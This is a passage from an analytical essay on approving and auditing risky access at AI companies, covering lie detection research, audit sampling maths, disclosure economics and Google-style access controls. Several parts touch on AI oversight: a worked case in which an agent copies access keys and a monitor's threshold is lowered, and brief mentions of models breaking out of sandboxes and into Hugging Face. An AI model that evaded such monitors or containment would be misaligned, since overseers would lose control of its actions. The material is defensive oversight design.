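The Australian states of Queensland and Victoria have a system that covers routine applications too. When police apply for certain surveillance warrants, a lawyer called a public interest monitor can attend, question the applicant and argue that the judge should refuse. There is little published evidence on how many omissions the monitors find. But the police at least expect questions from someone whose job is to look for weaknesses, whether or not the judge is suspicious.

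An opponent who gets only the applicant's papers can attack the reasoning but can't easily find facts the applicant left out, so the opponent needs the same right to search records as the approver. It also helps to choose someone who might really object. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) reports an experiment on group decisions in which a member who truly disagreed stimulated better thinking than one asked to play devil's advocate. A company could ask someone from the privacy team to oppose a request to read conversations, and someone who investigates a detector's alarms to oppose a change to that detector.

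This would take up to an hour or two of a second specialist's time per request. That time is justified for changes to what a flagship model learns, and perhaps for weakening a live safeguard. For small requests, the opponent would soon start copying objections from earlier ones.

### Questioning the applicant

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special aids or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

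If approvers questioned 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 were lying, and judged them with the same accuracy, they would suspect about 24 of the liars and about 370 of the 950 honest applicants. Of the people they suspected, 6% would be lying, barely more than the 5% they would find by picking applicants at random.

Hiring experienced interviewers may not help. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* notes that in the same meta-analysis, groups such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no better than novices at detecting lies. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, concludes that decades of research have found no reliable non-verbal signs of lying, so watching for fidgeting or a lack of eye contact probably won't help an approver.

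*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) considers two explanations for people's poor results at detecting lies. People might rely on the wrong signs, or the differences between liars and honest people might be too faint to use. The paper found more support for the second explanation. This weakens the case for training people to look for particular signs, but it suggests asking questions that make the differences bigger.

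An interviewer can look for omitted facts and misleading reasons by studying the evidence first and not revealing it straight away. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006), in which Swedish police trainees interviewed students, some of whom had stolen a wallet in a mock crime. Interviewers trained in the technique asked suspects for their own account before mentioning the evidence, then looked for contradictions. They judged about 85% of suspects correctly, against 56% for interviewers without the training. This was one experiment with a staged crime, and real suspects may prepare better stories. The technique also works only if the interviewer has some evidence, which is another reason to search the records before talking to the applicant.

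A good question has an answer that the approver can check. An applicant asked "When did this detector last catch something real, and who investigated it?" has to give a date and a name, whereas one asked "Did you consider everything relevant?" can just say yes. An applicant who has left out an awkward event must then disclose it or make a false statement, and can no longer claim that it didn't seem important. The company can keep the question and answer for any later investigation.

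Questioning is least useful when people repeat something false in good faith, because they aren't lying. An AI agent can produce a fluent explanation for nearly anything and has no facial expressions to study, so the approver would do better to read the record of what it did than to question it.

### Sending invented applications

In 2008 and 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the boards that approve medical research on people. *Human Subjects Research* (GAO, 2009) describes how GAO investigators invented a company with a mailbox for an address, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for women to use after surgery. The device resembled several examples of "significant risk" products in official guidance. The investigators sent their plan for human trials to three independent boards.

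The investigators told one board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale. The board didn't check the FDA's public database, which listed no such clearance. It approved the plan unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe".

Another board noticed that the plan referred to previous animal tests and asked for the results. The remaining board asked for a diagram that the invented surgeon would use to record incisions. The investigators gave up because they lacked the expertise to answer such thorough comments. A member of one of these boards later called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

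The boards that resisted the fake company asked for documents that a real company would have had and a fake one could not easily produce, so they did not have to detect a liar. GAO's investigators communicated only by email or fax, and GAO thought that a phone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed them.

Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards approve a fraudulent plan. GAO also picked boards with relatively light initial paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. Still, the test led the board that failed it to promise reforms. ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies that board as Coast IRB in Colorado, which admitted that it had relied too much on its members' professional credentials. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reports that Coast then announced it would close.

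GAO also tested the oversight of review boards by inventing one, registering it with the health department and advertising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the fake board to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The department told GAO that it did not check whether the information in registrations was factual. A developer that lets applicants suggest their own outside approver could have the same problem, and should at least confirm that the approver exists and knows the subject.

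GAO's fake contained false claims, which are easier to build into a test than omissions. To test for omissions, a company would have to write a request in which every statement is true and put the decisive fact somewhere else, such as in a test copy of the incident log. Approvers who check only the attachments would approve it. Such a test measures how well approvers catch omissions and can justify giving them better tools, but it doesn't reveal anything about a real request.

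### Comparing the stated reason with later use

Hospitals record which employees open which patients' files, but not normally why. In *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011), Daniel Fabbri and Kristen LeFevre tried to infer the reasons with software that searched the rest of the hospital's database for a link between the employee and the patient. A patient's appointment with a doctor would explain why that doctor had opened the file, and could also explain why a nurse who regularly works with the doctor had done so. The method could explain more than 94% of the accesses in data from the University of Michigan Health System.

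The software greatly reduces the work for auditors, but leaving 6% of a million accesses unexplained still gives them 60,000 to review. Many of these will be innocent, because hospitals don't record every conversation between staff. Some of the explained accesses are also improper. For example, a nurse on a celebrity's ward may have a good reason to open the patient's file once, but the same link to the patient would also explain a second look out of curiosity.

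A developer could link each opened conversation to an incident, a user's complaint or an approved project. The links should come from records that the applicant can't create. Otherwise, an engineer could open a support ticket and use it to explain their own snooping. Software can also check whether the conversations match the approved purpose, and someone should follow up if, for example, an engineer with permission to study fraud keeps opening conversations about divorce.

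Comparing approved uses with actual uses after the fact has exposed at least one serious misuse of genetic data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps genetic data from many studies and requires researchers to describe their planned use before they get access. A professor at Cleveland State University obtained some of this data and used it in research on race and intelligence. Other academics complained after he had published. NIH found that he had gone beyond the use it had approved and suspended his access, and the university dismissed him in 2022. He argued that the university was punishing him for controversial research.

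The complaints were possible because the professor published his results under his own name. Someone who used a company's conversation logs to look up an ex-partner, or to help a rival, would publish nothing. The comparison also came too late to prevent the misuse.

A change to a setting can be checked by comparing the effect the applicant predicted with the effect that followed. This often gives better evidence than records of what someone read, because the developer can keep the old setting running in the background and see exactly what the new one misses.

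### Protecting staff who report

Someone other than the applicant usually knows the omitted fact, as some of the officer's colleagues did in the Agent X case. A safe way to report it might have helped there, though loyalty can keep people quiet even when they are in no danger.

The best figures come from fraud against employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 *Report to the Nations* that tips had uncovered 43% of the cases it studied, over three times as many as any other method. About half of the tips came from employees. The study could include only detected frauds, and it dealt with offences such as theft and false accounts, but its findings are still a good reason to give staff a way to speak up.

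Legal protection for AI staff has gaps. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety employees of the largest developers when they report a breach of the law or a specific danger of catastrophe. It also requires these developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophe roughly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A colleague who knows that a request omits an awkward incident might not be protected when reporting it, so the company's own rules should explicitly cover reports of misleading requests.

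Staff can also correct a request only if they can see it. If requests go privately from the applicant to the approver, a colleague who knows an omitted fact won't know that it was left out. A company could show each request to everyone who works on the system concerned, with sensitive details removed, and let them write to the approver directly. This takes little effort, but it fails when the whole team wants the request to succeed. People with a grudge could also send in complaints, so the approver has to check a tip like any other claim.

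### Seven checks on one request

Suppose a developer monitors the AI agents that work on its code. The monitor scores each session from 0 (highly unusual) to 100 (routine) and raises an alarm if the score is below 30. On 12 October, a team leader asks to lower this threshold to 20 "to reduce false alarms". The team leader attaches September's alarm log and correctly states that all 400 alarms that month were false and that a threshold of 20 would have prevented 310 of them.

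The request doesn't mention that the monitor raised a true alarm on 7 October, when an agent copied access keys into a file where they didn't belong. It also omits that the session scored 24, so the monitor would not have raised an alarm with the threshold at 20. Nor does it disclose that the agent was working on the team leader's own project and that the security team stopped it for two days.

| Method | What would happen | Would it expose the omission? |
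|---|---|---|
| **Tracing claims to documents** | The approver compares the figures with September's log, and they match | No, unless the form asks for the date of the latest true alarm |
| **Searching the records** | A standard search lists every alarm up to the day of the request, including the one on 7 October | Yes, within minutes |
| **Appointing an opponent** | Someone who investigates alarms remembers the incident or looks it up | Very likely; much less likely if the opponent sees only the request |
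| **Questioning the applicant** | The approver asks when the last true alarm was and what it scored | Probably, because the team leader would have to disclose it or lie |
| **Sending invented applications** | The company learns whether its approvers usually look beyond the attachments | No |
| **Comparing the reason with later use** | The company keeps recording sessions that score from 20 to 29, and someone reviews a sample | Not the omission itself, but it could reveal what the new threshold misses |
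| **Protected reporting** | An investigator sees the request and tells the approver about the incident | Yes, if the investigator sees it in time and is willing to speak |

The search is the obvious place to start, because it is quick and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or courage. But if an investigator had wrongly closed the 7 October alarm as false, the search would list it among hundreds of others and the approver would have no reason to open it. Someone would need to re-examine a sample of the closed alarms, and "Calculating how much a check catches" explains how large the sample should be.

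After finding the true alarm, the approver should ask the team leader about it before deciding. The leader may have copied September's figures because October wasn't over, or may have been annoyed about losing two days. The approver may never find out which. The reason matters for any penalty, but the approver can judge the new threshold without knowing it.

The team leader also has a point. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, 400 false alarms take about 67 hours a month, and tired investigators may start to close alarms without checking them properly. The approver could lower the threshold to 20 for most sessions and keep it at 30 for any session that touches access keys. That would remove many false alarms and would still have caught the agent on 7 October, but the approver could only have thought of the exception for access keys after learning about the incident.

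## Calculating how much a check catches

Simple arithmetic helps show which of these checks are worth paying for. Suppose a company receives 1,000 access requests a year, of which 10 are improper, meaning that an approver who knew all the facts would refuse them. All the numbers in this example are assumptions, which a company would have to replace with its own. The share of improper requests is the hardest to estimate because nobody counts the ones that slip through.

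### One approver and one audit

The approver refuses 5 of the 10 improper requests and 50 of the 990 proper ones. That leaves 945 approvals, of which 5 (0.53%) are improper. Only 9% of the 55 refused requests are improper, so most complaints about refusals will be justified.

Someone who refused 55 requests at random would have the same 94.5% approval rate, but would stop only about one improper request every two years on average.

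An auditor then examines 100 of the 945 approved requests at random. The chance of missing all five improper ones is

845/945 × 844/944 × 843/943 × 842/942 × 841/941 ≈ 0.57

The audit therefore has about a 43% chance of finding at least one improper approval, if the auditor recognises every one they see. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance falls to about 24%.

A clean audit of this size is weak evidence that all the approvals were proper. Even if 26 were improper, the sample would miss them all about one time in 20. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor would need to examine 426 approvals, nearly half the total.

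Auditors need fewer checks if they concentrate on the approvals most likely to be improper. Suppose 200 of the approvals involve named conversations or live detectors, and four of the five improper ones are among them. An auditor who draws the whole sample of 100 from that group has a 94% chance of finding at least one improper approval. But applicants may learn which requests the auditors ignore, so some of the sample should still come from the other approvals.

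The same calculation works for alarms that investigators have closed as false. Suppose 20 of the 400 alarms closed in September in the team leader's case were real. Re-examining 55 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. If only five were real, the same chance would require re-examining 180, which would take 30 hours at ten minutes each. If only one was real, it would require re-examining 380. Sampling can reveal a habit of careless closing but is a poor way to find a single mistake. To catch single mistakes among the most dangerous kinds of alarm, such as those from sessions that touched access keys, the company should re-examine every closed alarm of that kind.

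### What a second approver adds

Two approvers who each miss half of the improper requests would together miss only a quarter if their mistakes were unrelated. They will probably miss more than that, because both read what the applicant wrote and can be misled by it in the same way.

Suppose the applications for four of the 10 improper requests leave out the decisive fact, so nobody could catch those requests by reading them. The approver catches five of the other six, the same total as before. A second approver who reads the same applications might catch the sixth but could not catch the four with the missing fact.

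| Arrangement | Missed because the fact stays hidden | Missed although the approver could see the fact | Total missed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One approver, application only** | 4 | 1 | 5 (50%) |
| **Two approvers, application only** | 4 | 0.17 | 4.17 (42%) |
| **One approver with records that expose half of the hidden facts** | 2 | 1 | 3 (30%) |
| **Two approvers with those records** | 2 | 0.17 | 2.17 (22%) |

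If a share h of improper requests hides the decisive fact and each approver overlooks a share m of the rest, then n approvers miss h + (1 − h)mⁿ of improper requests. Adding approvers shrinks only the second term, so even a hundred would miss 40% here. The 30% figure assumes that the approver acts on every fact the records expose. An approver who overlooked one in six of those as well would miss 33%, still less than two approvers without records would miss.

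This small gain is probably an overestimate, because two people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and each may rely on the other to catch problems. If each of them caught only 59% of the visible problems instead of 83%, the pair would do no better than one careful approver.

A second approver will also refuse some honest applicants. If this approver wrongly refuses proper requests at the same rate as the first, and for unrelated reasons, the company turns down another 47 proper requests a year to stop less than one bad one.

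These calculations don't cover an approver who is corrupt or afraid of the applicant. A second approver can help a lot in that case, because the applicant has to corrupt or intimidate two people. This is the better argument for requiring two approvals for changes to a flagship model.

The audit also catches less when applications hide facts. Of the five improper requests that the single approver let through, four hid the decisive fact. An auditor who only rereads the applications can recognise just the fifth, and a random sample of 100 has an 11% chance of including it. The 43% figure is therefore realistic only for an auditor who can search the records.

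### How large a penalty has to be

An audit can also prevent improper requests, if applicants expect it to find them. Let G be what an applicant gains from improper access, F the penalty, and p the chance of getting caught. Suppose that an applicant who gets caught loses the gain as well. The applicant then expects to gain (1 − p)G and to lose pF, so cheating doesn't pay if pF > (1 − p)G, or

F > G(1 − p)/p

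At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. At 1% it has to exceed 99 times the gain, and at 50% it only has to exceed the gain.

If a refusal has no consequences for the applicant, a dishonest applicant may as well try. Only approved applicants risk a penalty, and their risk depends on the audit. With 100 audits for 945 approvals, p is 10.6% even if the auditor recognises every improper request. The penalty therefore has to be about 8.5 times the gain to deter dishonest applicants, however many requests the approver refuses.

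But an engineer who looks up an ex-partner's conversations still knows what they said after getting caught, so the condition becomes F > G/p. At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain.

A company can't raise the penalty indefinitely. If losing the job would cost an engineer $200,000, and an engineer who is caught must also give back any gains, a 10% chance of dismissal deters gains of up to about $22,000. A foreign government could easily offer more. Severe penalties also do more harm when the auditor is wrong. If the auditor wrongly accuses one in 100 honest applicants, a sample of 100 produces, on average, about one false accusation and 0.5 correct ones. Better records are therefore a safer investment than harsher penalties, because they make detection more likely and can clear innocent people.

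The condition assumes that the applicant estimates the risk correctly and cares about the penalty. It doesn't fit an engineer who copies an outdated assurance into a request without weighing the risk. It fits AI agents even less well, because they have no job to lose.

### When silence should count against an applicant

Approvers can also learn from what an applicant doesn't mention. Economists have studied this since about 1980, mostly by looking at sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples later.

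If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Sellers know that buyers will reason like this, so they disclose the true number, even when it is low.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". An approver can take the same attitude when a form asks a precise question. If the team leader who wants a lower alarm threshold leaves the date of the last true alarm blank, the approver should suspect that it was recent. Asking before refusing would be sensible, since people also leave boxes blank because they are in a hurry.

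The argument needs strong assumptions. Milgrom notes that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which an approver usually can't do. The approver must also know that the missing kind of fact exists. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, cite earlier work showing that someone who has never thought of a subject learns nothing from silence about it. An approver who has never heard of the company's privacy-preserving tool won't notice that a request omits it. A checklist written by someone who knows the systems would fix that for common facts, but not for unusual ones.

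An applicant may also stay silent because they don't have the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't hurt the business. In one explanation, as described in *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), outsiders can't verify that a manager is uninformed, so a manager with bad news can pretend to know nothing.

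Suppose each request has a score from 0 to 100 for how good it would look to someone with all the facts, and every score is equally common. Suppose also that a quarter of applicants haven't found out the relevant fact, and the approver can't tell which. The equation that Bertomeu and colleagues give then implies that informed applicants withhold the fact if their score is below 33. The approver should treat a request that omits the fact as worth 33, the average score of the applicants who don't know it and those who withhold it. If q is the share of applicants who don't know the fact, the cut-off is 100 × √q/(1 + √q). Even when only one applicant in 100 is uninformed, informed applicants with scores below 9 can hide among the uninformed.

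Embarrassment has a similar effect. If everyone is informed but disclosure is as bad for the applicant as losing five points, perhaps because it exposes a friend's mistake, the same equation implies that applicants stay silent when the score is below 10.

A company can make ignorance a less useful excuse by requiring applicants to search certain records before they apply. It can also check its logs to see whether the applicant, human or AI, opened the incident report, though someone can open a report without absorbing its contents. This still gives the company an advantage over the outsiders in Dye's theory, who can't check what a manager knows.

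People are also less suspicious of silence than they should be according to the theory. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Approvers rarely get feedback on requests they approved, but auditors could provide it by telling them what applicants had left out.

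An automatic risk score might leave reviewers less informed. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports an experiment in which receivers saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and receivers could end up less informed than they would have been with no signal. An engineer whose request already carries a "low risk" label has less reason to mention an awkward incident. The company could wait to calculate the score until the engineer has submitted the form, though nobody seems to have tested whether that helps.

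### Choosing the favourable evidence

An applicant can answer every question and still mislead by choosing which evidence to show. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and finds that the seller will show the most favourable ones.

Suppose a detector is so poor that it passes a test only by luck, one time in 10. A team that runs the test three times has a 0.1% chance of getting three passes. A team that runs it 50 times has an 89% chance of getting at least three, and can then attach three genuine reports of passes to its request. The approver needs to know how many tests the team ran, and preferably to see all the results.

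*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of selection. Senders saw up to 50 pieces of evidence and could show one or three of them to a receiver. Senders with plenty to choose from mostly picked flattering evidence and had little need to show fewer pieces than allowed. Receivers became more sceptical when senders had more to choose from, but not sceptical enough. A minority of senders held back flattering evidence when the truth was bad.

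Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring senders to fill every space helps little when they have much more evidence than they can show. A form with three compulsory attachments would have the same weakness. In the experiment, receivers knew how much evidence existed, whereas an approver may not know whether there were three tests or 50. However, software at an AI company can record every test and attach the whole list.

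The chance to hide failures can also change what people do before they apply. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, 2016) models someone who picks a project and may later be able to choose whether to reveal the result. That person favours riskier projects, even ones with lower expected returns. Adding a challenger who wants to reveal bad results makes the choice efficient only if both sides have equal access to the information. If the challenger has better access, the person becomes too cautious. This supports giving someone who argues against a request exactly the same right to search the records as the applicant.

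### Choosing the test

An applicant who must disclose every result can still choose what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much this choice can matter. In its example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor must report the full outcome honestly, but chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run.

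A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions from one that points to guilt for all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and reasons correctly.

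The example also applies to a detector. If 30 of 100 proposed changes are safe, an engineer could choose a test that passes all the safe changes and 30 of the unsafe ones. An approver who accepts any change with at least an even chance of being safe would approve all 60 that passed, half of them unsafe. The approver would be right about 70 of the 100 changes, which is no better than refusing everything without a test.

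A duty of candour can't solve this, because nobody can disclose the result of a test that wasn't run. Kamenica and Gentzkow make a similar point about *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence in the defendant's favour. The rule makes control over which evidence is generated more important.

The approver can respond by choosing the test or by demanding stronger proof. If the approver required a 90% chance that a change is safe, the engineer's test could let through at most three unsafe changes along with the 30 safe ones.

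Few engineers could design a test this precisely, and most wouldn't want to. A team is more likely to keep using a test that its changes usually pass. The model also assumes that the approver knows how the test works, and an approver who doesn't could do worse than the judge. It also leaves out the possibility that the engineer tries several tests and reports the best. Medical journals guard against this kind of selective reporting by requiring researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and a company could make teams register a test before they run it.

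### Which claim to check

An approver may have time to verify only one of the applicant's claims. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, work out the best rule for a listener in this position when the speaker always wants a yes and can't be punished for lying.

In the paper's first example, a request has two qualities, each with a value between 0 and 1, and all combinations are equally likely. The listener should accept if the two values add up to at least 1. A listener who ignores the speaker can check the first quality and accept if it is at least one half, which gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The listener can reduce mistakes to one in six by letting the speaker choose which quality to prove and accepting only if its value is at least two-thirds. No other rule does better.

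For the 50,000 conversations, the two qualities might be how badly the detector is failing and how poorly the privacy-preserving tool works. The approver could let the engineer choose which one to prove but require strong proof of it, so that a weak case on both would fail.

This doesn't work when neither fact means much alone. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who says that two witnesses contradict each other, while the judge has time to question only one. The judge should first ask the lawyer what each witness will say and then choose one at random. If an engineer says that two logs disagree, an approver could likewise ask the engineer to describe both and then open one at random.

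With two facts and one check, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. This limit offers limited reassurance because it covers all requests together and the model gives equal weight to wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Wrongly approving a change to a flagship model's training can be far worse than delaying a good one. The results still hold if the listener gives the worse mistakes more weight, but the best rule may then refuse more often.

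The model also assumes that the listener knows which two facts matter, so it does not help with a third that nobody has mentioned. In other respects it underestimates what companies can do, since they can punish lies and can often check ten facts with one search.

It may not matter much who picks the claim to verify. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) reports an experiment based on this theory. It found no significant difference between how well receivers did when they chose what to verify and when the sender chose. An approver who knows little about detectors can therefore reasonably let the engineer choose, as long as the standard of proof is high.

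## Enforcing the decision and dealing with false statements

Software has to block whatever the approver did not allow. The approver in the earlier example let two engineers read 2,000 conversations for seven days. If the company's systems still let them open all 50,000, the limit depends on the engineers choosing to obey it. xAI already had a review process for changes to Grok's prompt when someone changed the prompt without going through it.

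### Turning an approval into a credential

A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof that someone may do something, such as a password or a digitally signed token. The company can turn the approver's decision into a token with limits, which its systems check every time an engineer opens a conversation.

| Limit | What the token allows | What the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | One named engineer, signed in with a physical security key | A colleague who borrows the token |
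| **Data** | The 2,000 selected conversations, with names replaced | Any other conversation |
| **Action** | Reading | Exporting, editing or deleting |
| **Purpose** | Work on the detector repair, which has its own project number | Any use after the project closes |
| **Period** | Seven days | Any use on day eight |

Limits on purpose are the hardest to enforce, because software can't tell whether an engineer opened a conversation to study fraud or out of curiosity. Google partly addresses this by requiring a "structured justification", such as a support case number. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain that software can then check that the data an employee opened belongs to the customer who raised the case. Software could not make that check from a sentence like "needed for support".

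### Multi-party authorisation at Google

Google has described its controls in unusual detail, though this is mostly the company's own account. A request for a customer's data goes through roughly these steps:

1. The employee starts with no access and gives a reason, such as an open support case.
2. Software checks that the employee is on the list for that data, is using a trusted device and has a valid reason. Google Cloud blocks access if the case is closed or the employee isn't directly linked to it.
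3. A second qualified employee approves or refuses.
4. If the customer has signed up for a service called Access Approval, the customer must also agree, and chooses when the access will end.
5. The employee gets temporary access, which the system logs.
6. The access ends when the time runs out, the customer revokes it or the case closes.

The third step may not always be required. Google Cloud (2025) states as a principle that nobody can access customer data without another person's approval, but it lists that approval as a condition only where the tools require it.

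For work on its live systems, Google also uses "safe proxies", intermediate computers that pass on only a fixed set of commands. According to Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services*, risky commands, such as deleting data, need a second person's approval. Barrett and colleagues recommend approving narrow actions where possible, so that the second person knows exactly what they are allowing. "Change this detector's threshold from 30 to 20" is much easier to judge than "administrator rights for the afternoon". The system should also compare the command that runs with the one the approver saw, so that nobody can alter it after approval.

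A second approval adds little if people are afraid to refuse. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer standing over the approver's desk, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards. They also warn that an attacker who can take over one office computer can often take over another of the same kind, and so act as both requester and approver. For very risky operations, Google also makes the requester confirm on a secured phone. This helps against a hacker but not against a dishonest employee, who would confirm the request.

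An unanswered Access Approval request counts as refused after 14 days, or sooner if it expires, according to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*. But once a request is approved, any Google employee who matches the approval's scope, including its justification and location, can use it. This presumably lets a support case pass from one shift to the next, but an AI company should approve each reader of private conversations by name. Google also warns administrators of its office software that revoking one approval does not end access under another that covers the same data, so a company's "revoke" button should cancel every overlapping permission.

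Customers can go further and keep the encryption key outside Google, so its staff can't decrypt stored data until the customer agrees. An AI company could give its internal approver control of the key to the conversation store. A manager who wanted to overrule a refusal would then have to get the key as well.

### Closed workspaces and logs

Once the engineers can read a conversation, they can copy it. A closed workspace makes this harder by keeping the text on the company's server and showing it in a window that blocks internet access, printing and copying to other programs. Anything that leaves the workspace, such as a table of results, goes through a separate check.

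OpenSAFELY, a British system for research on health records, removes most of the need for researchers to see the records. They write their analysis using invented data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. This would work for an engineer who wants to count types of fraud, but not for one who has to read conversations to see why the detector missed them. Even in a closed workspace, someone could photograph the screen.

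If an AI agent reads the data, the workspace has to be secure against an applicant that may be good at hacking. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from their sealed-off environments. A company should run a similar test before it lets an agent into a workspace containing private conversations.

The system has to send its log somewhere the applicant can't alter it. It can also expose tampering by giving each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry's text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing entry 400 then changes its fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an auditor. If the auditor's copy of the fingerprint for entry 500 no longer matches the one in the log, someone has altered the log.

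This method can't reveal an event that the system never recorded. It also depends on how detailed the entries are, and narrow commands leave a much clearer record than open-ended sessions. Barrett and colleagues point out that recording the start of an open-ended session on a powerful system reveals little about what the person did there, and that a knowledgeable insider can easily get round many tools for recording such sessions.

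### Common failures

In the simplest failure, an administrator approves their own request. Software can require a second person to approve each request, but an administrator who controls the list of approvers could add a second account, use it to approve the request and then delete the account. Changes to that list therefore also need independent approval, and the people who run the approval software should not be able to erase its log.

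People with standing access, which stays open whether or not they need it, can act without approval. In 2010 Google dismissed an engineer who had used his access to look into teenagers' accounts. He worked on the team that keeps Google's services running. Removing all access from such a team might leave it unable to fix an outage, so Google Cloud now describes a compromise in which staff request temporary membership of powerful roles. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also lists fewer standing privileges among the changes the company made after its models broke into Hugging Face.

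Shared accounts undermine both approval and audit. If eight people know the password to an account called "detector-team", the log shows only that one of them opened a conversation. A person who knows the passwords to two such accounts can also approve their own request. When an AI agent works under an engineer's account, nobody can tell which of them acted. Each agent needs its own identity, linked to the employee responsible for it.

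Permissions can also grow at renewal. Suppose the engineers ask for 50% more conversations each time. Four renewals would take them from 2,000 to 10,125, although no single increase seemed large. The approver should compare each renewal with the original permission and require evidence for the whole amount. Adding people or purposes should require a new request.

### Emergency access

Engineers call emergency access "breakglass", after fire alarms behind glass. Barrett and colleagues recommend restricting it to a small team, monitoring every use and testing it regularly. Emergency access to Google's internal network works only from rooms with extra physical security.

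At Google, teams might review the past week's emergency access in a regular meeting. Teammates are well placed to notice when someone keeps opening data they don't need. But they may also want to protect a friend, so a separate team should check a sample. Frequent emergencies can also mean that the normal route is too slow or lacks a tool people need.

Google Cloud customers have less control in an emergency. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that the system may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage and record that it did so. Google turns off automatic approval for certain services designed to give customers in Europe and elsewhere more control. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists cases in which the customer gets no such record, including when the law forbids Google to tell them. An AI company could likewise exempt some data, such as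 conversations about health, from automatic approval, though some repairs would then take longer.

The UK and the EU both let authorities act first in an emergency, but they set different deadlines. The UK rules cover urgent warrants to intercept communications. The EU's AI Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even for those purposes, police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority first.

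| | Urgent UK interception warrant | Urgent live facial recognition in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can start** | The agency, once a minister has agreed | The police |
| **Deadline** | A judicial commissioner must decide by the end of the third working day after the warrant was issued | The police must request permission within 24 hours |
| **If the approver refuses** | The agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can | The police must stop immediately |
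| **What happens to the data** | The commissioner can order its destruction or limit how the agency keeps and uses it | The police must delete all the data, results and outputs |

The EU deadline applies only to the request, so it may not be stricter than the UK deadline, although it looks stricter. The AI Act doesn't say how soon the approver must answer. The UK deadline applies to the decision but counts only working days, so a warrant issued on the Thursday before Easter could run for a week before anyone had to review it.

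A clear advantage of the UK's flexible rule on data is that a commissioner can let an agency keep the part of an unjustified interception that reveals plans for a bombing. But the agency may then benefit from an emergency it should not have declared, and a refusal does not make what the agency did before it unlawful. Automatic deletion removes more of the incentive to declare unjustified emergencies.

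A company could combine the stricter parts of both. The system would alert the approver as soon as an engineer used emergency access, and end that access after 24 hours unless the approver had agreed to it. After a refusal, the company would delete the engineer's copies, including notes and any training examples made from them. It could keep one sealed copy if an investigator needed evidence of what the engineer had taken. The original conversations and the access log would stay in place.

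Claims of urgency can also be false. US law allows a company to give police a user's data without a court's permission if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given users' details the previous year to hackers who posed as police officers with urgent requests. Calling the police force on a number found independently takes a few minutes and would expose many impostors, even when the request came from a hacked police account.

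### Stopping and restarting

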